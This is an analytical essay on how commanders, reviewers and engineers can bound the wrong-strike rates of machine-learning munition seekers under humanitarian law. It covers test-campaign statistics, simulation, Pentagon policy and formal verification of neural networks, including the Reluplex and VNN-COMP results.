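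The sum suggests a way to limit unknown unknowns without naming them. Analysts with aerial photographs can identify the objects in the rectangle that don't match any tested category. Those objects count towards u, and the commander assumes the worst about them. The rate here stays within twice the documented rate only if they make up no more than one object in 1,000, or two in the whole rectangle.

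Sorting objects into familiar and unfamiliar is slow, and it can fail. An analyst marks a tractor as familiar, but the seeker may be responding to the mud under it. The sorting therefore finds unfamiliar kinds of object but misses shortcuts like this one. It is still better than a test percentage without a list of objects.

A fair objection to the fourth premise is that the law lets an infantry platoon fight in a town at night, though nobody has certified its error rate. But each soldier has a legal duty to look, hesitate and hold fire if something seems wrong. The seeker has no such duty, so somebody else has to do that work before launch. The objection does show that the limit needn't be a precise number, since commanders have always worked with rough estimates such as "at most a few, and none beyond the river".

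Of the three readings, this one fits the proportionality rule best. It also assigns fault for the generator to whoever had the relevant knowledge. If the documentation listed the kinds of object tested, the commander could have noticed that the list included tents and lorries but no machinery. If it contained only a percentage, the fault lies with the people who wrote it and the reviewers who accepted it.

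### A risk matrix

Blanchard and colleagues propose turning such judgements into thresholds with a risk matrix adapted from the engineering literature. The matrix combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, which is scored from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
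| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

They then adjust the rating for *background knowledge*, which they grade as strong, medium or weak. The grade depends on the available data, the soundness of the assumptions, how well people understand the system, and whether experts agree. A wrong strike with a likelihood below 0.2 but weak background knowledge could rate the same as an event in the 0.2–0.4 band with strong knowledge. This adjustment is how the proposal deals with epistemic uncertainty. It does so better than comparing copies of a model, because data on generators would still be thin even if the copies agreed about the generator.

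If the strike on the hospital counts as serious and unlikely, the matrix rates it negligible. If the assessors grade their knowledge as weak and move the strike one column to the right, the rating jumps to high, skipping low. The rating then depends almost entirely on the assessors' judgement of their own knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues accept that likelihood and severity are subjective, which is partly why they want background knowledge made explicit. They also present the matrix as a starting point and note that critics have attacked such matrices generally.

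The rating bands are much too wide for weapons. A munition that hits a hospital in one attack in six gets the same rating as one that does so in one attack in a million. The rating also changes with the unit of counting. A serious harm with a 1 per cent chance per attack is rated negligible. Over 100 attacks, if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the same weapon is rated extreme. (For a frozen seeker the chances aren't independent, because a mistake tends to repeat.) Finer bands and a fixed unit of counting would solve both problems.

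The final step of the proposal raises a legal objection that finer bands would not meet. To decide how much risk is tolerable, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy,

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ).

In the formula, I is how far the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how much its use would serve a competing interest such as national security. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the abstract weights of the two principles. A high W favours protecting the principle, and a low W favours the weapon. But IHL balances only *incidental* harm against military advantage. It doesn't allow an army to set aside the ban on attacking civilians, however much a weapon would add to national security. The formula could help states decide which weapons to permit by treaty, provided commanders don't confuse it with the proportionality rule. Blanchard and colleagues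 assign no numbers to the terms, because there is no consensus on the risks and the numbers might look arbitrary.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In a June 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether good test results can justify a system whose workings nobody can explain. Such a system might have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, as Seeker B did with its mud, and the same logic could later produce disastrously wrong ones.

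He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They would set a threshold in national policy for each class of system, based on its function and the consequences of failure, and testers would measure each system against it. He suggests a scale from zero to ten, with ten for decisions on nuclear weapons and a high or very high mark for other uses of force. Commanders could then assume that a weapon issued to them is lawful when used within its prescribed limits.

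That assumption is reasonable, since a captain can't repeat the work of a national laboratory. But it makes the written limits important, because the commander relies on the reviewer, and the reviewer considers only the intended circumstances of use, which include the generator. If the limits don't mention untested kinds of object, nobody in the chain has considered them. Boothby also doesn't say how anyone would arrive at a number on the scale. A fixed mark for a class of weapon would be hard to set, because the same seeker is far more dangerous at the edge of a town than at the front.

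Boothby also wants testers to have "a complete list of the factors" that can make a system go wrong, and to check whether the system reliably alerts its operator when it isn't working as designed. Kwik and Van Engers quote two computer scientists, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who write that for complex tasks "one cannot create a complete list of scenarios in which the system may fail". Strictly speaking, both claims can be true. Testers could probably list every broad cause, including "misidentifies unfamiliar objects", but that entry wouldn't help anyone foresee the error with the generator. An alert wouldn't help either, because the seeker was working as designed, and Boothby himself notes that a system can do that and still perform its task incorrectly.

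He argues that investigators can identify, understand and learn from a human decision-maker's errors, but may not be able to do the same with AI. He is partly right, but he underestimates how well a machine's errors can be investigated. A soldier can't relive the moment when he fired, and his memory of it may be poor. If the image of the generator survives, engineers can run it through the frozen seeker a thousand times, with the exhaust covered or the trailer removed, and find out what raised the score. The harder problem, as Kwik and Van Engers point out, is that some weapons destroy themselves on impact.

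Kwik and Van Engers go further than Boothby and conclude that fully opaque AI would be inconsistent with IHL. Their reasons are strongest for investigations after an attack. For the attack itself, they accept that a commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave and does not need to trace its calculations. A well-supported upper limit on the rate of wrong strikes would provide much of that understanding, even for an opaque model.

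### Does knowing that one does not know create a duty?

Articles 50 and 52 of the Protocol require an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. These rules depend on somebody noticing the doubt. A soldier who sees a warm shape behind a hospital may think it doesn't look quite like a tank. But the seeker's score was 0.999, so no threshold or alert based on that score would have stopped the dive.

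Any doubt about such an object has to come from a person before launch. A commander can know that the tests covered only tents and lorries, and a reasonably well-informed person would take that gap into account. Together with the duty to take feasible precautions under Article 57, this makes a good case that recognized ignorance creates a duty.

The objection to a duty to hold back whenever unknown failures are possible is that people are always ignorant of something, so the duty would stop every army from using any weapon, including rifles. It could also increase civilian harm if a commander used a large bomb instead of the munition. Spazian and colleagues observe that requiring people to understand and anticipate autonomous systems may place a heavier burden of responsibility on them than conventional weapons do.

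Each argument is right about a different kind of ignorance. A commander who knows only that learned systems can fail in strange ways can do nothing about it except prefer places where such a failure would hurt nobody. If the commander knows that a specific seeker has never been exposed to a generator, a snowfield or a particular kind of ambulance, somebody can run the missing test or change the search area.

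In the hospital case, the second option would have removed only 1.6 per cent of the rectangle, a circle of about 0.8 square kilometres with a radius of 500 metres around the tents. Excluding that circle would have protected the hospital from any mistake the seeker could make inside it, including mistakes nobody has foreseen, provided the munition's navigation worked. It would not have protected a generator behind a bakery that was missing from the map. There, the commander would have to exclude built-up ground altogether, keep an operator on the video link, or accept a risk she can't quantify. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and lawyers will disagree about how much military advantage she must give up to avoid a danger she can't describe.

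The duty is strongest for the developers and reviewers, who have more time and information than she does. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war that began in 2003. Investigators found that a main cause was too little attention during design to finding the system's weaknesses. As a result, the operators didn't know about weaknesses they could have guarded against.

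After the first strike on a generator, the failure is a known type with at least one recorded case. Every munition with the same frozen seeker has the same fault, and the army has to find the cause and either correct it or warn the other crews. A commander who hears the report and orders another launch over a hospital, with the same seeker and the same search area, can no longer claim that a reasonably well-informed person would not have expected the failure.

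## What testing can show about failure rates

Before an attack, a commander needs an upper limit on wrong strikes. This limit usually comes from a test campaign, in which engineers fly many trial missions and count the failures. A campaign with no failures supports a limit only under assumptions that often don't hold for machine-learning systems.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the unknown chance that the munition fails on a mission. If missions are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is

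(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A munition that bad would therefore produce at least one failure in about 19 campaigns out of 20. Engineers who see none in 300 missions can rule out rates of 1 per cent or more with "95 per cent confidence". For any n, the limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

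Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), the number of missions a ministry has to pay for.

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

One failure in 300 missions raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the engineers need 473 missions in total with no other failure.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure, but people often misread it as the probability that this munition's failure rate is below 1 per cent. If every munition a ministry bought failed 2 per cent of the time, about one in 430 would still complete 300 missions without a failure, and every one of those would have a failure rate above 1 per cent.

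### What counts as a trial

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies to each object or each mission. The seeker in the first example mistook one object in a thousand for an armoured vehicle. If it examines 2,000 such objects on a mission, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86 per cent. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 200,000 objects, and demonstrating that rate would require testing nearly 600,000 independent objects.

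They would also have to be really independent. Engineers often take many test images from one flight, with the same light, the same camera and the same few fields. If each flight supplies m images and the errors within a flight have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 3,000 images from 30 flights, 100 from each. If the errors are uncorrelated, a clean record supports a limit of 0.1 per cent. With a correlation of only 0.1, the images are worth 275, and the limit is 1.1 per cent. If every image from a flight shares the same fate, the engineers have 30 trials and a limit of 9.5 per cent.

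### Conditions that no test covered

The bound also assumes that the test missions resemble the real ones. Say a campaign has established a rate of at most 0.1 per cent, but one real mission in ten takes place in conditions that no test covered. The munition might fail on all of those, so the overall rate could be as high as

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.09%.

Another ten thousand clean missions in the old conditions would barely change this figure. But 300 clean missions in the new conditions would put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate there and 0.19 per cent on the overall rate. The limits for the old and new conditions each have 95 per cent confidence, so the overall limit has at least 90 per cent. This assumes that someone can identify the untested conditions, and that they still account for a tenth of missions even though the enemy has a reason to increase that share.

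The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI for national security, also ties reliability to performance "under given conditions". It uses "robustness" to mean maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A test campaign with no failures is evidence of reliability, but it is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the engineers varied the conditions.

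### A hundred munitions with one model

An army launches 100 munitions that all carry the same model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of striking the wrong object. If the errors are independent, the commander should expect about two wrong strikes. There is a 13 per cent chance of none and a 5 per cent chance of five or more, and ten or more would be extremely unlikely. If the errors are perfectly correlated, because the munitions all fly over the same valley in the same light, there is a 98 per cent chance that none strikes the wrong object and a 2 per cent chance that all 100 do.

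The average is two in both cases, so the figure in the test report would be the same. Real munitions will fall somewhere between these cases, and only a campaign that flies several munitions under the same conditions can show where. But flying 100 copies over one field on one morning tests only one set of conditions, which is the same problem as with the 30 flights.

Shared errors do have one advantage, which is that the crew can detect them by sending one munition ahead. If they see it go wrong, they can hold back the other 99. With fully shared errors, this cuts the expected number of wrong strikes from 2 to 0.02. With independent errors, it barely reduces the number. The crew lose time and surprise, and they need a video link that the enemy hasn't jammed.

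### Simulation

Nobody wants to fly 2,995 live missions with a munition that destroys itself, so engineers run most of their trials in a simulator. A clean record there limits the failure rate in the simulated valley. To carry the result over to the real one, they have to compare the two. They can fly some missions live, then rerun each in the simulator with the recorded weather, terrain and traffic. The real failure rate is then at most

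the failure rate in simulation + the rate of missions that succeed in simulation but fail live.

Suppose 3,000 simulated missions and 60 live missions all run without a failure. The simulated missions limit the first term to 0.1 per cent and the live missions limit the second to 4.9 per cent, for a total of 5 per cent. The live missions would have supported a limit of 4.9 per cent on their own, so by this method the simulated missions do not lower the limit.

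Engineers can do somewhat better by comparing measurements, such as the seeker's score or the miss distance, because each live flight then gives them more information than a yes-or-no result, but the live flights still limit what they can claim. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wants developers to validate simulations with live data. It also says that operational tests alone cannot adequately address the complexity of AI models, so it needs simulators as well.

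Simulations are most useful for finding failures. A search program can vary the sun angle, the paint and the background until the seeker makes a mistake, and engineers can then stage the same scene on a range. If the failure happens there too, it is solid evidence even if the simulator is flawed. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, includes this kind of adversarial testing among its methods. But the share of runs that fail in such a search isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. If 40 of 1,000 runs fail, the munition may fail far less often than 4 per cent of the time in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

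### Reusing a test and picking a winner

The 5 per cent chance of a misleading result applies to one munition and one test campaign. If twenty suppliers each enter a seeker with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a failure is 1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰, or about 63 per cent. The same problem arises inside one company when engineers run twenty versions through the same 300 test cases and submit the one that passes.

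The Pentagon intends to choose autonomous systems partly by competition. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October 2026 about Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of these systems: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." Competitions are a good way to find the better systems, but the winner's score tends to overstate how well it performs. A ministry that wants a failure rate should test the winner again on new cases. Combat provides real conditions, but it puts real people in the place of test targets, and a legal review has to come before it.

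Testers can correct for repeated attempts with relatively few extra trials. To keep the overall chance of passing a version that fails too often at 5 per cent across twenty versions, they can allow a 0.25 per cent chance for each. Each version then needs 597 trials without a failure, compared with 299 if only one version were tested. This works even if the engineers build each version after the last one fails, provided that they learn only that it failed. If the testers give them the images that the seeker got wrong, the engineers can train on those images, and a clean score on them no longer supports any limit on the failure rate.

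### After each update

Strictly speaking, a bound on the failure rate applies only to the version tested. If a manufacturer updates the seeker every month and the ministry wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent each time, it needs 35,940 failure-free test missions a year.

For the seeker alone there is a cheaper method. Engineers replay recorded images through the old and new versions and count how often the two disagree. Nobody has to label the images, because

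the new error rate ≤ the old error rate + the rate of disagreement.

This method works well for a small correction but not when engineers retrain from scratch. Image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs, and a limit of 16 per cent is too high to be useful. The method also fails for flight policies, because a different turn changes everything the camera sees afterwards.

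A change in how soldiers use a weapon can also make its test results out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator has made the final decision to attack. If a drone of this kind picked the wrong target once in 50 missions and its operator caught 19 of every 20 mistakes, its record would show one wrong strike in 1,000 missions. If the army then let it attack without approval, the rate would rise to one in 50, even though the software had not changed.

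### What official practice requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires realistic testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and is robust enough to keep unintended attacks rare and their consequences small. After the initial operational tests, the services must test again when the system changes, to make sure its safety features still work. The directive doesn't set a failure rate or say how much confidence is enough, so one programme could comply after 30 missions without a failure and another after 3,000.

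In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text appears to remain in force. The same order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These could supply the missing numbers, but the order allows for classified versions, so outsiders may never see them.

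More technical advice comes from the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon set up in 2023. According to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, its purpose is to find methods for assuring that AI is trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines work together. In April 2025 Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published the centre's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models. The guidebook makes recommendations on development, testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and covers both the operator's trust and the system's trustworthiness. There is no sign of a later edition, and its recommendations don't replace the directive.

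A testing guide should cover crews' trust in a weapon, because crews learn little about rare failures from experience. Fifty launches without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but a crew with that record will probably feel sure of the munition.

The Pentagon's general guidance is moving towards using tests to draw conclusions about conditions that weren't tested. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, on the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) say that evaluation is expected to "expand beyond executed test conditions" and describe an AI system's capabilities, limitations and risks. They also say this is expected to change the cost and schedule of tests. The aim is right, but evaluators need a reason to think the results carry over to untested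 conditions, and more trials in the tested conditions don't provide one.

Meanwhile the department wants faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on weapons against drones that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. They must accept test results that another service has already cleared, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

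The services can pool test results when the model and the conditions are the same. If the Army has run 150 trials without a failure and the Navy another 150, together they have 300, and neither needs to start again. With learned systems, it is hard to judge what counts as a "material change". An approving officer may see a retrained model as a routine software update, but it counts as a new system when calculating the bound on the failure rate. Moving the same model from a desert base to a snowy one changes no software, but the old trials may be weak evidence of how it will perform there.

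### Failure rates too low to test

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing cannot demonstrate that software is reliable enough for the most critical systems. Civil aviation's target for its worst failures is on the order of one in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would still take 34 years.

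Redundancy does not remove the need for long testing to show that a system rarely fails. Several teams can write the same program separately and have the computers vote, so that the system fails only if most of the versions fail together. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, simultaneous failures should be extremely rare. But showing that the failures are independent at such low rates takes as much testing as the redundancy was meant to avoid. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program, which failed on the same inputs much more often than independence predicted. There is at least as much reason to expect shared mistakes from learned models trained on the same data.

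Defenders of these weapons reply that international humanitarian law does not require a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion, since lawful shells go astray far more often. If a limit of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent per attack is enough, a defence ministry needs 299 or 2,995 test missions without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon meets it. With cheap drones, inert warheads and mock targets, that many tests are affordable.

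I think this reply succeeds against the argument from low rates, but it leaves the argument from many conditions standing.

A munition that fails on every snowy night would still have about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 test missions without a failure if one mission in 2,000 took place on such a night. A low average failure rate does not help a commander who launches it on a snowy night, so she needs an upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions.

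Setting a separate limit for each combination of conditions multiplies the number of missions needed. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and day and night make 24 combinations, which need 71,880 missions at 2,995 each. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 combinations, which need more than 300,000 missions even for a limit of 1 per cent. Engineers can run far fewer missions if they have grounds to believe that conditions act separately, so that a seeker that works in snow and works in darkness also works when it is both snowy and dark. For a learned model, this assumption also needs testing, because the model may rely on a cue that disappears only when the two conditions coincide.

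A reviewer can also reduce the testing required by approving the munition only for summer daylight over open ground and withholding approval for the other 23 combinations of conditions until they have been tested. The limited approval would require one campaign of 2,995 missions.

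## What formal verification of neural networks can certify

Testing the munition in 24 combinations of season, terrain and light takes 24 campaigns, because a mission without failures is evidence only about similar missions. A mathematical proof could replace some of that testing. In *formal verification*, engineers specify a property, such as "the score stays below 0.5", and a set of inputs. A program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or to find an input that violates it. If it does neither before time runs out, the result is inconclusive.

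A proof requires a set of inputs that somebody can define exactly, but it holds without a confidence level or any assumption that the inputs in use resemble those in a test.

### A proof by hand

Most of the networks that engineers verify contain *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tiny network with two of them might compute

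y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation, *interval bounds*, tracks the smallest and largest value that each step could produce. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails, although the claim is true. The bound is loose because it includes the case where both ReLUs output 1 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

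Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim about 1.5. The inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1, so 1 is the maximum.

Testing does worse when a claim holds for almost every input. The claim "y stays below 0.99" fails for only about one input in 10,000. An engineer testing 299 random inputs has a 97 per cent chance of seeing no failure, while the case split finds the counterexample directly.

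Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many to check one by one. Practical verifiers use bounds to rule out most combinations without examining them, and split into separate cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### Collision avoidance in 2017

The study that made neural network verification widely known was about ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it into certified avionics. An experimental replacement used 45 small neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

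Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included testing the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that simulation could not rule out faults in situations that had not been simulated.

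Their program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily letting some ReLUs hold inconsistent values. It repairs these one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to the rest.

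The team checked ten properties, some on dozens of networks and some on one. They proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also proved a limit on one score for distant, slower aircraft in 41 of the 45 networks, after about 110 hours of computing, and got no answer for the other four. In one network they found an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Signs of that fault had already appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

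In the results Katz and colleagues report, 35 of 36 networks violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The program had correctly refuted the property, but the property turned out to be unnecessary. A property that is too weak would be harder to notice, because the proof would succeed.

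Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

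is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up n such expressions, one for each condition in the puzzle, and its output reaches n only if some input meets every condition at once. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every puzzle of this type. Trained networks are usually much easier than the worst case, but a supplier can't promise a ministry that the next version of a seeker will be verifiable in a week.

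### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties grew larger and more complex every year up to 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The competition's main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

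| Task | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| A large older image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

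Nine years after *Reluplex*, three tools solved every ACAS Xu case, and the winning tool finished many of them in about two seconds. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases let only a single pixel change, and even a huge network can be tractable when the set of inputs is narrow.

The 94 per cent does not predict the result for a new seeker. Almost a third of the cases come from one task with networks of about 4,000 parameters, and without it the figure falls to 91 per cent. The people who proposed the tasks also chose them to be neither trivial nor impossibly hard. In some image tasks they removed cases that a simple method could prove, so the winner scored lower than it would have on an ordinary sample.

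Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Competition entrants lose 150 points for an incorrect result and gain 10 for a correct one, yet the fourth-place tool returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winning tool returned one such result, on a task in which the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

A false proof is more dangerous than a false alarm, and it may go undetected in the competition's scoring. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the task's designers had already removed the images for which a standard attack found one. The other 77 proofs may be sound, but the competition gives little reason to rely on them. Ladner and colleagues propose,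 as a long-term goal, that tools output proofs that a separate program could check.

Reviewers would also need to ask what a supplier means by "verified". SobolBox, another entrant, tests a network by searching sampled inputs for extreme outputs, and it reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

Even a sound proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. The air-combat agent whose results changed from one graphics chip to another had the same problem. The competition's checks allow for differences of up to 0.0001 in the outputs. If a seeker attacks at a score of 0.5, a proof that the score stays below 0.49 gives more assurance than a proof that it stays below 0.49999, because rounding is less likely to push the score up to 0.5.

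### Robust against what?

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *local robustness*. An engineer chooses a photograph x and a small number ε, then uses a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

For the seeker's images of 128 by 128 pixels, that set holds 3 to the power of 16,384 images, roughly 1 followed by 7,800 zeros. No test campaign could check more than a tiny fraction of them. But the set is itself a tiny fraction of all possible images, whose number is roughly 1 followed by more than 39,000 zeros. Almost every change that matters on a battlefield lies outside the set, because a cloud, a tarpaulin or a slightly different angle alters many pixels by far more than one step. In a competition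 task about indoor robots, the verifiers considered camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Local robustness also doesn't mean that the label is right. If the seeker mistakenly gives the diesel generator behind the hospital a score of 0.999, a verifier might well prove that the score stays high under every one-step change.

A buyer can still learn something from failed proofs that test scores don't show. The three traffic-sign networks were between 82 and 96 per cent accurate on German signs. The winning tool proved none of the 45 robustness properties and found counterexamples to 36. Although some of the changes to the images were as large as 15 steps, a reviewer who had seen only the accuracy figures would have had no warning of these failures.

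Engineers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained for changes of two steps classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly and was provably robust on 66 per cent. For eight steps, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks exceed 90 per cent accuracy on the same collection. An army that insisted on such proofs might therefore get a seeker that makes more mistakes in ordinary use, and its lawyers would have to decide whether that trade protects civilians.

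### Rules on measured quantities

The ACAS Xu properties are more useful because each input is a physical quantity. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is closer than a given distance, straight ahead and approaching" as inequalities on distance, angle and speed. Anyone can then read the rule and dispute whether it is the right one.

Some learned parts of a weapon take instrument readings as inputs. Engineers could use a verifier to try to prove that a munition's flight policy never commands a dive below a set height unless the crew has enabled attacks, whatever the fuel, wind and position. The policy learned from simulated flights and may behave unexpectedly when it meets a combination of readings that the simulator never produced. A proof over the whole range of readings would cover that combination too.

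Such rules can also expose some unknown unknowns. The one-measurement seeker described earlier was trained on heat readings of up to 8, yet gave a hotter generator a score close to 1. Even without thinking of generators, a cautious engineer could have written a rule that the score must stay below the attack threshold for any reading above 9. A verifier would have refuted the rule at once, showing the engineers that the seeker could give attack-level scores to objects hotter than any it had trained on. The equivalent rule is harder to write for a real camera, since an image is rarely unusual just because one reading is too high.

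### The behaviour of the whole system

Proving that a network gives the correct advice in a given situation, such as "turn right", doesn't prove that the aircraft will turn in time or that the next piece of advice won't undo the first. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

*Closed-loop* verification addresses this. Engineers describe the vehicle by an equation for how its state changes, with the network supplying the controls:

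next state = f(state, network(state)).

Reachability methods start with a set of possible states, compute a region guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach one step later, and repeat. If none of these regions overlaps a forbidden region, such as "below the ground", the system is safe for that many steps. Each computed region is slightly too large, and the excess builds up, so after many steps the proof may fail even though the system is safe. Another method is to find a boundary that the system can never cross from inside, which covers all future time in one proof.

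The 2026 competition included stability and safety problems of this sort. One problem used a drone controller in a simplified two-dimensional world, with six input variables and a network of 275 parameters. The winner settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12. In another task, networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters had to keep simulated machines within safe limits from every permitted starting state, and six of the 12 cases failed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), from a separate competition for closed-loop systems, reported that some tools had become up to ten times faster within a year.

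These proofs apply to the real world only as far as f describes it accurately. For the drone, f was a small neural network that engineers had trained to imitate the physics, so the proof applied to the network and not directly to the physics. Aerodynamics is understood well enough for engineers to bound the difference between the two. They have no equations that would let them do this for the behaviour of an enemy, or of a family deciding whether to drive home.

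### Why "never selects a civilian vehicle" has no proof

To prove that the seeker never selects a civilian vehicle, engineers would have to write

for every image x in C, score(x) is below the attack threshold,

where C is the set of all images of civilian vehicles. The property on the right is trivial to state. The difficulty is that nobody can define C. A formula that picked out exactly those images would be a perfect recognizer of civilian vehicles, and an engineer who had one could put it in the munition and throw the seeker away.

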